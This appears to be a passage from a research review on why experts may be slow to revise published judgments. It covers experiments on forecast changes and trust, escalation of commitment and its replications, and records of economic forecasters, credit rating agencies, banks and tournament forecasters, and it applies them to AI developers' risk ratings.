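One of the paper's four authors is Francesca Gino, a former Harvard Business School professor whose tenure Harvard revoked in 2025 after allegations of data fabrication in other papers. *Report of Inquiry Committee Concerning Allegations against Dr. Francesca Gino* (Amabile and Kaplan, 2022) covered four allegations. Gino denies misconduct and sued the university. In November 2026 the judge ruled for Harvard on all eight claims but did not decide whether misconduct had occurred (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*). Gino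 asked the judge to reconsider the ruling on one claim (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*).

Less is known about the data in the 2019 paper. John and colleagues linked to their data and materials, so others can check them. Harvard's repository lists the article without a retraction notice, but that is weak reassurance. Many Co-Authors, an online project, asked all 143 of Gino's co-authors where the data in their joint studies came from, but it publishes their answers without vetting them. The paper's findings shouldn't carry weight unless other work supports them.

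John and colleagues first examined a competition in which 84 entrepreneurs pitched to investors, who sometimes contradicted them with facts. Only 20 entrepreneurs changed their position. John and colleagues reported that these 20 were 5.87 times more likely to reach the final than the others, but that figure is an odds ratio. The published numbers imply that 11 of the 20 advanced, compared with 11 of the 64 who did not change their position, so those who changed were about three times as likely to advance. This was only a correlation, since entrepreneurs who listened to criticism may also have had better businesses.

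In an online experiment, 311 people read about an entrepreneur whose profit forecast had left out labour costs. Half read that he corrected the forecast and half that he insisted it was right. On seven-point scales, those who read that he corrected it rated him as more intelligent (5.13 against 3.97) and less confident (4.50 against 5.65), and they were more willing to send him to the next round.

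In experiments, how people judged someone who changed position depended on the job and on what prompted the change. When 186 people chose between two candidates, one of whom had changed position in response to facts, 73% preferred that candidate as an engineer and 49% as a motivational speaker. People thought that someone who changed their view on whether capital punishment deters crime had better judgment if a research study had prompted the change, and worse judgment if it followed another person's opinion.

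These results seem to contradict the snow experiments, in which changing a forecast reduced trust. The difference may be that the audiences had different information. Participants who knew that the profit forecast was wrong thought less of an entrepreneur who defended it. Students who saw only two different snow forecasts had no evidence that Monday's was wrong, and they trusted the provider less for changing it. Once they learned the outcome, the students in the first two experiments also preferred a changed forecast that proved right to an unchanged one that proved wrong. A developer that raises a rating because of evidence it keeps confidential may therefore lose more trust than one that publishes the evidence, but no experiment described here compared the two directly.

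Data from John and colleagues also suggest that people misjudge how others will react to a change of mind. They asked 198 people to take a position on why an indigenous community in Chile had refused a power company's money, and then showed them contrary evidence. Participants predicted that changing their minds would make them look 0.65 points more intelligent and 1.10 points less confident than holding firm. A separate group that judged such people rated those who changed their minds 1.36 points more intelligent and 0.93 points less confident. Participants were therefore roughly right about how much less confident they would look, but expected only about half the gain in perceived intelligence.

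John and colleagues argue that people still refuse to back down because doing so is embarrassing. In the paper's last experiment, 816 participants decided whether to change their position on the same dispute, knowing that either one stranger or 20 would judge them. About 56% changed it with one judge and 51% with 20. John and colleagues treated this as a general effect of privacy, but their published coefficients suggest that privacy mattered only under one of the two payment rules they used. If the groups were about equal in size, an overall gap this large would arise by chance roughly one time in ten. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that private review would make people more willing to revise.

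### Paying people to look well informed

Most of these experiments studied only audiences, but *Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, 2022) studied both experts and their audience in a laboratory game that rewarded experts for their reputation.

The game used balls with a coloured shell and a hidden core, each either blue or orange. The core stood for the truth and the shell for the expert's evidence. Each ball came from one of two urns with equal probability. In the informative urn, the shell always matched the core, while in the uninformative urn, the two colours were unrelated. A reporter saw the shell and announced a colour. An evaluator then saw the announcement and the core, and estimated the chance that the ball had come from the informative urn. Reporters earned more when this estimate was higher, and evaluators earned more when it was accurate.

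Reporters had to announce a blue shell truthfully but could call an orange shell blue. In some rounds 60% of the cores were blue, and in others 80%. In the 60% rounds, an orange shell had a 67% chance of containing an orange core, so announcing it honestly would probably prove right. In the 80% rounds the chance was only 43%, because so few cores were orange, and a reporter who honestly announced an orange shell would look wrong more often than right.

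The experiment's 94 participants each played 64 rounds. In the later rounds, when they had experience, reporters planned to be honest 49% of the time when 60% of the cores were blue and 37% when 80% were. Evaluators gave the following average estimates of the chance that the reporter had been well informed.

| Announcement and truth | 60% of cores blue | 80% of cores blue |
|---|---|---|
| Announced blue, core was blue | 54 | 56 |
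| Announced blue, core was orange | 35 | 30 |
| Announced orange, core was orange | 59 | 59 |
| Announced orange, core was blue | 15 | 17 |

Evaluators judged reporters most harshly when an unexpected announcement proved wrong. This was reasonable because reporters could announce orange only if the shell was orange. A wrong orange announcement therefore proved that the ball came from the uninformative urn, whereas a wrong blue announcement might have come from a well-informed reporter who had hidden an orange shell.

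These estimates determined what a reporter who saw an orange shell could expect to earn. When 80% of cores were blue, calling the shell blue led to an average estimate of about 45, and calling it orange led to about 35. When 60% were blue, the honest report did slightly better, at 44 against 42. Reporters still planned to misreport about half the time in those rounds, so some hid unexpected evidence even when they gained nothing by it.

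About 41% of reporters mostly misreported under both conditions, 30% were mostly honest under both, and 15% switched from honesty to misreporting when blue became more likely. The theory allows for both those who mostly misreported and those who switched, because with 60% blue cores either honesty or misreporting can be a reporter's best choice, depending on what evaluators expect. Meloso and colleagues thought that a dislike of lying could explain those who were mostly honest under both conditions.

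Evaluators had trouble working out what the reporters were doing. When reporters misreport more often, a blue announcement reveals less about their evidence, so evaluators should give less weight to whether it proves right. Instead they gave this more weight, and the gap between their estimates for right and wrong blue announcements grew from 19 points to 26. Meloso and colleagues showed that evaluators would behave this way if they mistook accuracy for honesty. The mistake made misreporting less profitable, but not by enough to make honesty more profitable than misreporting when blue cores were very common.

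In another version, computers replaced the human evaluators and treated every announcement as honest. Reporters then learned to be honest when 60% of the cores were blue. So an audience that trusts experts can give them an incentive to be honest, provided that the truth is uncertain enough beforehand and is revealed afterwards.

An assessor who finds a warning sign in an AI model that most people expect to be safe is in a similar position to a reporter with an orange shell. If the assessor raises the alarm and nothing happens, the audience may think less of them than of someone who wrongly gave reassurance. Nobody in the game had an earlier forecast to defend, so it doesn't test Li's prediction about when experts will contradict themselves. It does support the more general idea that people distort what they know to look competent.

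### From students to regulators and investors

Changing a snow forecast lowered trust modestly, by an average of 0.14 to 0.35 points on a six-point scale. Trust was higher overall when the final forecast proved right, but the penalty for changing was no smaller. Changing lowered trust by 0.20, 0.25 and 0.49 points in the three experiments when the final forecast proved right, and by 0.06, 0.14 and 0.22 points when it proved wrong, though the difference in the second experiment could have been chance. Participants had some reason to prefer a forecast that was right from the start, because an accurate forecast on Monday would have given a school an extra day to prepare.

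There is only weak evidence that giving a reason for changing a forecast reduces the penalty for changing it. It comes mainly from John and colleagues, who suggested but did not test that people might be penalized less if they present a change as a response to evidence, at least on factual rather than moral questions. A developer's risk rating involves both the factual question of whether a model can help make a weapon and the moral question of how much of that risk is acceptable.

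Nearly all the participants were students or people recruited online, and the investors at the pitch competition were the only professional audience. Regulators, shareholders and journalists read risk ratings for different purposes. A higher rating may oblige a regulator to act or cost a shareholder money, and a journalist can print the old rating next to the new one. These readers could judge a changed rating more harshly than the students did. They could also be more forgiving, because candour is more useful to a regulator who deals with the same company for years than to a student who sees twelve forecasts from an invented provider.

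None of these experiments used a forecast about AI. Researchers could run a direct test by showing regulators or investors a risk rating that had risen from "very low" to "low", giving only some of them the evidence behind the change, and comparing their trust in the developer with that of readers who saw an unchanged rating.

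## Experiments on escalation of commitment

In Christiano's and Li's arguments, experts hold back a revision because of what other people will think of them. Escalation of commitment, which means continuing or increasing investment in a course of action after evidence that it is failing, can in principle happen without an audience. People who made the original decision may persist to keep believing it was a good one. If this happens with risk ratings, a developer's staff could be slow to change their minds even when writing a confidential memo.

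### Two divisions and $20 million

Barry Staw, an American organisational psychologist, introduced the idea in 1976 with an experiment on business students, *Knee-deep in the Big Muddy*. It had four steps:

1. The participant played a senior executive at an invented company with two divisions, consumer products and industrial products. Over ten years both had slid from healthy profits to small losses.
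2. The company had an extra $10 million for research and development, and all of it had to go to one division. Some participants chose the division themselves and briefly wrote down why. Others read that someone else had chosen.
3. The story jumped forward five years. Half the participants learned that the chosen division had returned to profit while the other sank further, and half learned the reverse.
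4. The participant divided another $20 million between the divisions in any proportion.

In *Escalation Bias*, Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993) worked from Staw's original materials. The 119 participants who had made the first choice themselves put 64.8% of the new money into their original division after bad results and 46.0% after good ones, or about $13.0 million and $9.2 million respectively. The tendency to invest more after bad results was weaker among participants who had inherited someone else's choice.

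The case in Staw's experiment has no correct answer. Under standard economics, new money should go wherever it will earn the most from now on, but participants could not tell where that was. One could argue that the failing division needed the money more, or that the recovering one deserved it. The experiment could therefore show that people treat their own decisions differently from other people's, but not that they decided badly. Anyone who accuses a developer of updating too slowly also lacks a correct answer to compare its decisions with.

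### Why people might persist

Staw attributed this persistence to self-justification. Withdrawing the money would mean admitting a mistake, while adding more leaves open the possibility that the decision was right. This fits the finding that people persisted most when they had made the decision themselves and it had gone badly.

Sunk costs alone can't explain why the participants in Staw's experiment who made the first choice behaved differently, because every participant saw the company spend the same $10 million. A sunk cost is money already spent. Economists say it should not affect a decision, because no choice can recover it, but an older idea is that people dislike wasting it.

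Loss framing starts from prospect theory, a psychological account of risky choice in which each further loss hurts less than the one before. Suppose a company has lost $10 million on a project. It can stop, or it can spend another $5 million for a 30% chance of recovering everything. Continuing loses $10.5 million on average, so stopping is slightly better. But if pain grows with the square root of the loss, stopping causes 3.16 units of pain and continuing causes only 2.71 on average. A newcomer who ignored the first $10 million would see a 70% chance of losing $5 million and a 30% chance of gaining $10 million, and would decline.

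The effect of being close to completion can look like a sunk-cost effect, because a project that has used most of its budget is usually also nearly finished. Finishing it may then be sensible, since little remains to be paid. Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014) noted in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* that some researchers think earlier experiments confused the two effects.

Persistence can also come from a rational hope of recovery. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, a sceptical online essay, quotes a 2007 argument by McAfee and colleagues that past spending is often evidence about how much more a project will need. If a project is equally likely to need any whole number of millions from one to ten, the first million has a one in ten chance of finishing it. After eight million without success, the next million has a one in two chance.

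In *Preference-based escalation*, Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009) proposed a simpler explanation for the effect of responsibility. People who choose an option usually prefer it, whereas people who are assigned one may not. In two experiments, participants who had not made the first choice but preferred it reinvested about as much as those who had made it. Once the researchers took preferences into account, responsibility had no further effect.

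A preference of this kind need not be a bias. Suppose someone who chose a division thinks it 70% likely to be the better one, while someone assigned to it thinks 50%. Both see bad results that are twice as likely if the division is the worse one. The first person's estimate should fall to 54% and the second's to 33%. Both have updated correctly, and the first still has more reason to invest. This doesn't explain why Staw's participants invested more after bad results than after good ones, since bad results should lower everyone's confidence. But when people change their own ratings less than an outsider would, they may simply have started with a stronger view.

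### What happened when others repeated the experiment

Staw's result has been hard to reproduce. In *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, Singer and Singer (1986) repeated only the condition in which participants had made the first choice and then received bad news, and found no escalation. According to Armstrong and colleagues, the Singers' 96 participants put an average of 46% back into the failing division, compared with 64.8% in Staw's experiment.

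Armstrong and colleagues used Staw's case but changed the decision to one about advertising or product design. Their 365 participants, all business students, made the first choice themselves. Some saw five years of results and others saw the same figures labelled as five quarters, to check whether people persisted because they thought the investment needed more time.

| Decision | Period shown | Participants | Reinvested after bad results | Reinvested after good results |
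|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development (Staw) | Years | 119 | 64.8% | 46.0% |
| Advertising | Years | 79 | 57.8% | 58.8% |
| Advertising | Years | 26 | 55.5% | 64.8% |
| Advertising | Quarters | 28 | 64.3% | 53.6% |
| Advertising | Years | 56 | 49.8% | 50.4% |
| Advertising | Quarters | 49 | 58.1% | 54.2% |
| Product design | Years | 59 | 45.8% | 48.5% |
| Product design | Quarters | 68 | 47.5% | 56.3% |

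In five of the seven new comparisons, students reinvested slightly less after bad results than after good ones, and the two exceptions could have been due to chance. On average, they reinvested 54.1% after bad results and 55.2% after good ones. Students typically explained that they wanted to spread their bets and avoid abrupt changes until they knew more, which Armstrong and colleagues thought sensible. Several of the groups were small, so a modest effect could have gone undetected.

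A more recent attempt, *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021), used Staw's own case, translated into Polish. The analysis covered 365 people, about 50% more than in the original. Participants gave more money to a division that had done well, and whether they had made the first decision made no detectable difference. The sample was large enough to detect fairly small effects of responsibility or results alone, but Staw's claim depends on an interaction between them, which takes a larger effect or many more people to detect.

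Białek and colleagues also left out the step in which participants wrote down their reasons, because Staw's hypothesis did not mention it. This omission is unfortunate for applying the result to risk assessments, since a risk report is a long written justification. Armstrong and colleagues did ask students to explain their first choice and still found no escalation, so the missing step probably does not fully explain the failure.

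Other attempts have given Staw's result more support. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, rebuilt the experiment using the standard methods of experimental economics. People reacted differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and they had made the initial investment. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, found partial support for Staw's result. The *Knee-deep in the big muddy* entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the Polish attempt as failed and a 2022 study by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt as mixed.

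The experimental record doesn't justify assuming that people who made a decision will defend it more strongly after bad news. Escalation may require particular conditions, such as a sense of loss, and researchers disagree about what those conditions are. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), a study of 257 undergraduates, found that responsibility and bad results both contributed to escalation but neither was necessary.

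### What the pooled studies add

In 2012, Sleesman, Conlon, McNamara and Miles published a meta-analysis of the causes of escalation. According to the summary in *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, escalation is several behaviours, some more rational than others. Their causes include the wish to protect one's image, conflicts of interest between managers and owners, and a lack of information or alternatives. Better awareness of a bias would do little to stop a manager who persists because the company rewards persistence.

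Roth and colleagues pooled 98 estimates of the sunk-cost effect from research published between 1976 and 2013. They separated two kinds of decision that earlier reviews had mixed together. In a utilisation decision, someone decides whether to use a product they have already paid for, as when a person goes to the theatre only because they paid for the ticket. In a progress decision, someone decides whether to put more resources into an unfinished project. Deciding whether to keep a released AI model available has features of both.

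The pooled results gave clear evidence of a sunk-cost effect, and its size depended on the kind of decision. In utilisation decisions, it weakened with time after the payment. It was larger among young people and students, and economic training did not reliably reduce it. Meta-analyses can overstate an effect if studies that found no effect are less likely to be published. The sunk-cost effect is also only one possible cause of escalation, so evidence for it does not restore confidence in Staw's finding about personal responsibility.

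Some of the evidence against the effect comes from games in which players' choices had actual consequences. In a computerised treasure hunt that Friedman and colleagues ran in 2007, players mostly ignored what they had spent on reaching an island when deciding whether to keep digging there. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral reported in 2020 that the same participants showed a sunk-cost effect in hypothetical stories and the opposite tendency in a behavioural task. People's answers about how they would spend an invented company's money may therefore be a poor guide to what they do at work.

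### From committing money to committing a name

Participants in these experiments allocate funds, while risk assessors publish judgments that may support a release, but both tasks depend on how people weigh new evidence. Schultze and colleagues (2012) found that participants who had started a course of action evaluated information they had already gathered with a bias towards reinvestment, and that this bias accounted for part of the effect of responsibility. This is the best reason to expect escalation in risk ratings, because weighing evidence is most of an assessor's work. Bazerman, Beekun and Schoorman's 1982 experiment on performance evaluation is an even closer parallel. Armstrong and colleagues counted it as a successful extension of Staw's work to personnel decisions.

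At an AI developer, the people who wrote or approved a rating in February may have to decide in August whether it still holds, so they would be reviewing a decision for which they were personally responsible. Bringing in a new assessor might not help much if Schulz-Hardt and colleagues are right, since one who already agreed with the rating would tend to defend it too. People may even take on other people's commitments. Olivola found in 2018 that people were more likely to go on eating a bland cake if someone else had put time, effort and money into it.

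Developers are probably more publicly committed to their positions than the students in Staw's experiment, who published nothing. In a 1979 experiment, Fox and Staw found that "trapped" administrators, whose jobs were insecure and whose policy had met resistance, stuck to a course of action more than others did. A safety team that argued for a release over internal objections would be in a similar position.

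The money already spent on training and launching a model is a sunk cost. But much of what a developer could lose by raising a risk rating is future money, such as sales lost during a delay or the price of new safeguards. A company that keeps a rating low to avoid those losses is responding to an ordinary financial incentive, so escalation of commitment is not needed to explain its decision.

Other features of the experiments have no good counterpart in risk assessment. More funding might have turned a failing division around, but repeating that a risk is "very low" does not reduce it. The closest equivalent to reinvesting would be strengthening the safeguards until the old rating became true, which could be a welcome form of escalation. A rating also never nears completion, although the product launch that depends on it does.

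The bad news in the experiments was also much clearer than evidence about AI risk usually is. In the version that Armstrong and colleagues used, the failing division lost $4.16 million in its fifth year while the other earned $1.28 million. When evidence is less clear, both biased readings and justified delays in updating are more likely.

Two findings suggest that escalation might be weaker in risk assessment than in business cases. In *Harm to others reduces the sunk-cost effect*, Hamzagic, Derksen and colleagues (2020) found a smaller effect when continuing would hurt other people, as keeping a mistaken safety rating might. Participants in most experiments make only one follow-up decision, but Armstrong and colleagues cited earlier studies in which escalation appeared at first and then disappeared after repeated bad news. A developer that publishes a risk report every few months repeats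 the decision each time, so any escalation should be easier to find in the first reassessment than in the fourth.

It isn't clear how far results from students apply to professional assessors. Roth and colleagues' data show a larger sunk-cost effect among students, which suggests that the experiments overstate the effect, but Armstrong and colleagues found no difference between students with and without business experience. In a 1990 study of oil exploration, Garland and colleagues found no sunk-cost effect among people familiar with the kind of decision they faced.

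Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester (2026) ran two experiments with innovation managers and found that how much the managers escalated their commitment depended on whether they had previously persisted too long with a failing project or dropped a promising one too early. A developer's memory of an earlier false alarm could have a similar effect, but the experiments concerned new products, not safety ratings.

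### Telling escalation from fear of an audience

Participants in Staw's experiment put their names on their answers, so the experimenter could see who had backed a failing division. Some of what looks like self-justification may therefore be a response to reputational incentives.

Confidential estimates would help to show whether escalation explains an unchanged rating. If a developer's staff privately raised their estimate of a risk soon after an incident but the published rating did not change, reputation or the duties attached to a higher rating would be a better explanation than escalation. If the private estimates were also slow to change, the cause could be escalation or the unconscious bias that Christiano described. Comparing these staff with colleagues who had no part in the first rating could narrow this down further, provided that both groups had started with the same view of the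 risk.

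## What the records of other forecasting and rating professions show

Economic forecasters, credit analysts and bankers have for decades published judgments they could later revise, and most of the outcomes eventually became known. Unlike the students in the experiments on audiences and escalation, these people had jobs and reputations to protect. Researchers can also test some of their records for slow updating without knowing what evidence each forecaster had.

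### Testing a record without seeing the evidence

A rational forecaster's probability today equals the average of the probabilities that may follow, so an upward revision in March should not help predict the revision in April. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, turned this principle into a test of whether forecasters' revisions correlate with their earlier ones. A positive correlation suggests that they incorporate news into their forecasts gradually, as Christiano's Bob did.

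Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, devised a test that also uses the size of the changes. They defined movement as the sum of the squared changes in a forecaster's probability *p*, and uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and zero when the forecaster is certain. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

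When a probability moves from *p* to *q*, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*). A rational forecaster expects *q* to equal *p* on average, so this difference averages zero at every step.

Two coin tosses illustrate the rule. Beforehand, the chance of two heads is 25%, so the uncertainty is 0.1875. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to zero and the movement is 0.0625. If it lands heads, the probability rises to 50%, then goes to zero or 100% after the second toss, for a total movement of 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, the same as the initial uncertainty.

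Now suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.5, then 0.6, then 0.8, and the event happens.

| Step | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Total | 0.09 | 0.25 |

The movement is only about a third of the fall in uncertainty. A forecaster whose record looked like this on average would be updating too cautiously, and a published 80% should typically have been higher.

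One such stream proves nothing, though, because a forecaster who updates correctly can produce it. In Christiano's example, the forecaster starts at 10% and waits for a visible sign. If no sign ever comes, the probability falls gradually towards zero with a total movement of about 0.00004, while uncertainty falls by 0.09. The missing movement occurs in the one case in ten where the sign appears and the probability jumps by at least 90 points.

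Augenblick and Rabin showed that a single stream of forecasts can rule out rational updating if it moves a great deal, but not if it moves very little. A rational forecaster who starts at 50% has an expected total movement of 0.25, and because movement is never negative, the chance that the total exceeds 5 is at most 5%.

### Economic forecasters

Nordhaus examined forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and found that revisions correlated positively with earlier revisions in 50 of 51 tests. The pattern is striking even though the tests are not independent, since many of the forecasters were probably reacting to the same events.

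Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984), in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, studied about 1,200 changes made between 1978 and 1982 to the forecasts of four major forecasters and their consensus. The forecasts incorporated news slowly, which Nordhaus and Durlauf thought was consistent with an aversion to "inconsistency", meaning large, rapid changes. This is close to the incentive Christiano described decades later, but other causes could produce the same pattern.

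One of those causes is averaging. Suppose many forecasters initially estimate a quantity at 0 when its true value is 2, and each receives a private signal about as reliable as that initial estimate. Each should move halfway towards their own signal. The errors in the signals cancel across the group, so the average forecast moves to 1. Someone who could see all the signals would forecast almost 2. The consensus will keep rising as more evidence arrives, even though nobody has updated too slowly.

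Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, found widespread evidence of this kind of rigidity in US and international forecasts. They compared each forecast revision with the error that remained after it. Across 13 US series, when the consensus forecast rose by one point, the outcome was on average about 0.7 points above the revised forecast, so the consensus had moved about 60% as far as it should have.

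In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (2020), Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues applied the method to individual forecasters as well as the consensus, using 22 series from two American surveys, each with about 40 forecasters at a time. The consensus underreacted in 17 series, and the result was statistically significant at the 10% level in 12 of those. Individual forecasters tended to overreact in 14 series, again significantly in 12. They clearly underreacted only when forecasting unemployment and short-term interest rates. Bordalo and colleagues estimated that forecasters typically responded to news about 50% more strongly than they should have.

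A consensus forecast can respond too slowly to new evidence even when individual forecasters overreact to it. The same could be true of an AI developer whose published rating combines the views of many staff. If each of them has seen different evidence and they don't share it, the rating will lag behind what they collectively know.

Bordalo and colleagues also considered whether reputation could explain their results. Forecasters who smooth their revisions should underreact even when forecasting the current quarter, but overreaction was more common there too. Staying close to the consensus should also produce underreaction. Trying to stand out from rivals would produce overreaction, but participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters overreacted even though they were anonymous.

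The other survey, Blue Chip, publishes its forecasters' names. Four series appear in both surveys. In the table, a positive number means individual forecasters underreacted, and a negative number means they overreacted.

| Forecast | Anonymous survey | Named survey |
|---|---|---|
| Real GDP growth | −0.15 | 0.11 |
| Three-month Treasury rate | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Ten-year Treasury rate | −0.19 | −0.18 |
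| Top-rated corporate bond rate | −0.22 | −0.14 |

If publishing names made forecasters reluctant to revise, the numbers for the named survey should be higher. They are clearly higher only for GDP growth, where the gap is within the margin of error and the anonymous record starts three decades earlier. This rough comparison shows no sign of a large reputation effect, but it could miss a modest one, especially since anonymous forecasters may have employers who read their work.

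Ehrbeck and Waldmann (1996) tested reputational explanations more directly in *Why Are Professional Forecasters Biased?*, using forecasts of US Treasury bill rates. In the models they tested, as in Prendergast and Stole's, weak forecasters imitate the pattern of revisions typical of able ones. Ehrbeck and Waldmann found biases in the opposite direction, towards the habits of forecasters with large errors, and concluded that psychological explanations fitted better. Their result is evidence against the idea that forecasters know what ability looks like and imitate it, but weaker evidence against the idea that forecasters like Bob may be trying to please an audience that dislikes changes of mind.

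In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Risk assessors with the same tendency would make too much of minor test results and too little of a serious incident.

### Credit rating agencies

A credit rating is a letter grade for how likely a borrower is to repay. It resembles an AI developer's risk rating more than an economic forecast does, because it uses a short scale of categories instead of exact probabilities, and a change can oblige other people to act. Rating agencies say publicly that they change a rating only when they think they are unlikely to reverse the change soon.

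Credit rating agencies uncommonly reverse a rating change, and one downgrade tends to be followed by another. If an agency always published the nearest grade on its short scale, it would often downgrade a borrower and then quickly upgrade it again. A borrower that has just slipped below the line between two grades needs only a slight improvement to cross back, but must deteriorate by a whole grade to reach the next line.

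Löffler (2005), in *Avoiding the Rating Bounce*, used a formal model of the rating process to show that a policy of avoiding rating reversals can explain why rating changes are rare, come in runs, and lag behind changes in the borrower's risk. The policy can lose more information than checking borrowers only twice a year would.

A simple example, not Löffler's, shows how this works. Suppose an agency waits until a rating is one and a half grades out of date and then changes it by one grade. A borrower's condition worsens by half a grade every quarter for six quarters. The agency downgrades the borrower in the third and fifth quarters, and the final rating is still one grade too high. The second downgrade was partly predictable because, after the first, the borrower had to deteriorate by only one more grade to trigger another downgrade but improve by two to trigger an upgrade.

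In *How Rating Agencies Achieve Rating Stability* (2004), Altman and Rijken compared agency ratings with the predictions of statistical models. They found that agencies waited until the gap between the two passed a threshold, and then closed only part of it. This caution about changing ratings explained more of the ratings' stability than the agencies' practice of assessing borrowers over the long term, which is the reason the agencies give. In *A Point-in-Time Perspective on Through-the-Cycle Ratings* (2006), Altman and Rijken estimated that the agencies' approach delayed downgrades by more than half a year and upgrades by even longer.

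Borrowers usually pay for their own ratings, so an agency that mainly wanted to please its customers would be slow to downgrade and quick to upgrade. Agencies are slow to do both, which fits a general preference for stability better, though it doesn't rule out favours to particular borrowers.

Rating agencies defend themselves by saying that users want stability. Cantor and Mann (2007), who worked at Moody's, examined the trade-off between stability and accuracy in *Analyzing the Tradeoff between Ratings Accuracy and Stability*. Some investment funds are allowed to hold only bonds above a certain grade, and some loan agreements raise the interest rate after a downgrade. If an agency downgraded a borrower and reversed the decision three months later, funds might have sold the borrower's bonds and bought them back unnecessarily.

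This defence is reasonable, partly because investors have other sources of information. Bond prices react to news every day, and agencies can announce that a rating is under review before they change it. Investors can therefore use the rating as a steady benchmark and the market price as a current estimate. No market price tracks the risk that an AI model will help someone build a weapon, so readers of a slowly updated AI risk rating would lose more than investors do.

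An investor who knows that credit rating agencies wait before changing a rating can treat a first downgrade as a warning that another may follow. Readers of an AI developer's risk report could make the same adjustment only if the developer told them how much evidence it requires before it changes a risk rating.

### Banks and acquiring companies

Staw's laboratory result on escalation has been hard to reproduce, but *Escalation at the Credit Window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) found signs of similar behaviour in nine years of records from 132 Californian banks. A bank acknowledges a likely loss on a loan by setting money aside for it, and later writes off what it cannot recover. Both steps revise the earlier judgment that the borrower would repay. When senior executives left, banks tended to set aside more for losses and write off more bad loans.

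This would be expected if executives were defending loans made while they were in charge. But a new executive also has a reason to recognise losses quickly, because the predecessor will get the blame and later results will look better by comparison. The bank's owners might also have replaced the old executive because they had already decided to deal with the bad loans. The turnover evidence links the timing of the revision to who is in charge, but it doesn't show whether the old or the new executive's judgment was distorted.

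Marius Guenzel, a finance professor at the Wharton School, found a cleaner way to study commitment in company takeovers. Suppose a company agrees to buy a business for one million of its own shares when each is worth $50. If the share price rises to $55 before the deal closes, the business costs $55 million instead of $50 million. The extra $5 million is a sunk cost, so it should not affect whether the company later sells the business.

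Knowledge @ Wharton's *How sunk costs affect firms’ investment decisions* reported Guenzel's finding that sunk costs affect whether companies later sell businesses they have acquired. His data covered 558 acquisitions by publicly held companies between 1980 and 2016, after filtering. When the buyer paid a fixed number of shares, a rise in its share price made the deal more expensive. In these deals, the sunk-cost effect reduced the rate at which companies later sold what they had bought by 8% to 9%. A rising share price might also reflect good news about the buyer, which could be a sensible reason to keep the business. But Guenzel found no such effect in deals with a fixed dollar price and a varying number of shares, which makes that explanation less likely.

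The effect was concentrated in the years when the chief executive who had made the acquisition was still in office. The money was just as irrecoverable under a successor, so the effect seems to have come from personal responsibility for spending it. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' explanation, that people who choose an option already preferred it, doesn't easily account for this result, because the extra cost did not depend on how much the chief executive had wanted the deal.

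Guenzel attributed the behaviour to a wish to justify one's own past decisions. But a chief executive who sells an expensive acquisition also admits a mistake to shareholders, which is more embarrassing when the price was higher. The takeover data are therefore better evidence that past costs influence later decisions than they are for self-justification as the reason.

The closest equivalent for AI risk ratings would be a change in the staff who approve them. If a rating rose soon after its main author left, with no new evidence, a plausible explanation would be that the old author had been committed to the earlier judgment. But the new author might also have wanted to start with a cautious rating.

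### Tournament forecasters

Forecasting tournaments provide records from people with far less at stake. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) examines a tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015 and produced more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 geopolitical questions. The main analysis covered 515 people who had each revised forecasts on at least ten questions. The average forecaster made an initial forecast and one update per question, and the average update was 20 percentage points.

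Atanasov and colleagues measured people's updating habits on a random half of the questions and used them to predict accuracy on the other half. They scored accuracy from 0 to 2, where lower is better and always forecasting 50% earns 0.5. An untrained forecaster with average habits would have scored 0.36. The table gives the predicted score when one habit is a standard deviation below or above average and the others stay the same.

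| Habit | Below average | Above average |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts per question | 1.1: score 0.39 | 2.8: score 0.33 |
| Average size of an update | 10 points: score 0.33 | 31 points: score 0.39 |
| Share of forecasts that repeated the last one | 1%: score 0.35 | 37%: score 0.37 |

The best forecasters made small, frequent updates. Atanasov and colleagues divided forecasters into four groups by the size and frequency of their updates. Those who made small, frequent updates had an average score of 0.29 (lower is better), compared with 0.43 for those who made large, infrequent ones.

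The two habits seem to help for different reasons. People who made small updates had better forecasts from the start, so they had less to correct. People who updated often started no better than others but ended up more accurate, and they logged in more and followed more links to news. Re-entering the same forecast was weakly associated with poor accuracy, but the link was no longer clear after accounting for intelligence and thinking style. This is not enough to treat a repeated "very low" as evidence of bad judgment, particularly on a scale with so few categories.

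Telling assessors to make smaller changes would also be a mistake. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's final forecasts as if each update had been larger or smaller. Shrinking the updates by up to 30% made the scores as much as 4% worse, while enlarging them by 20% to 30% improved the scores by only 0.3%. About 65% of forecasters would have done better with larger updates and 25% with smaller ones, so on this measure people updated slightly too little.

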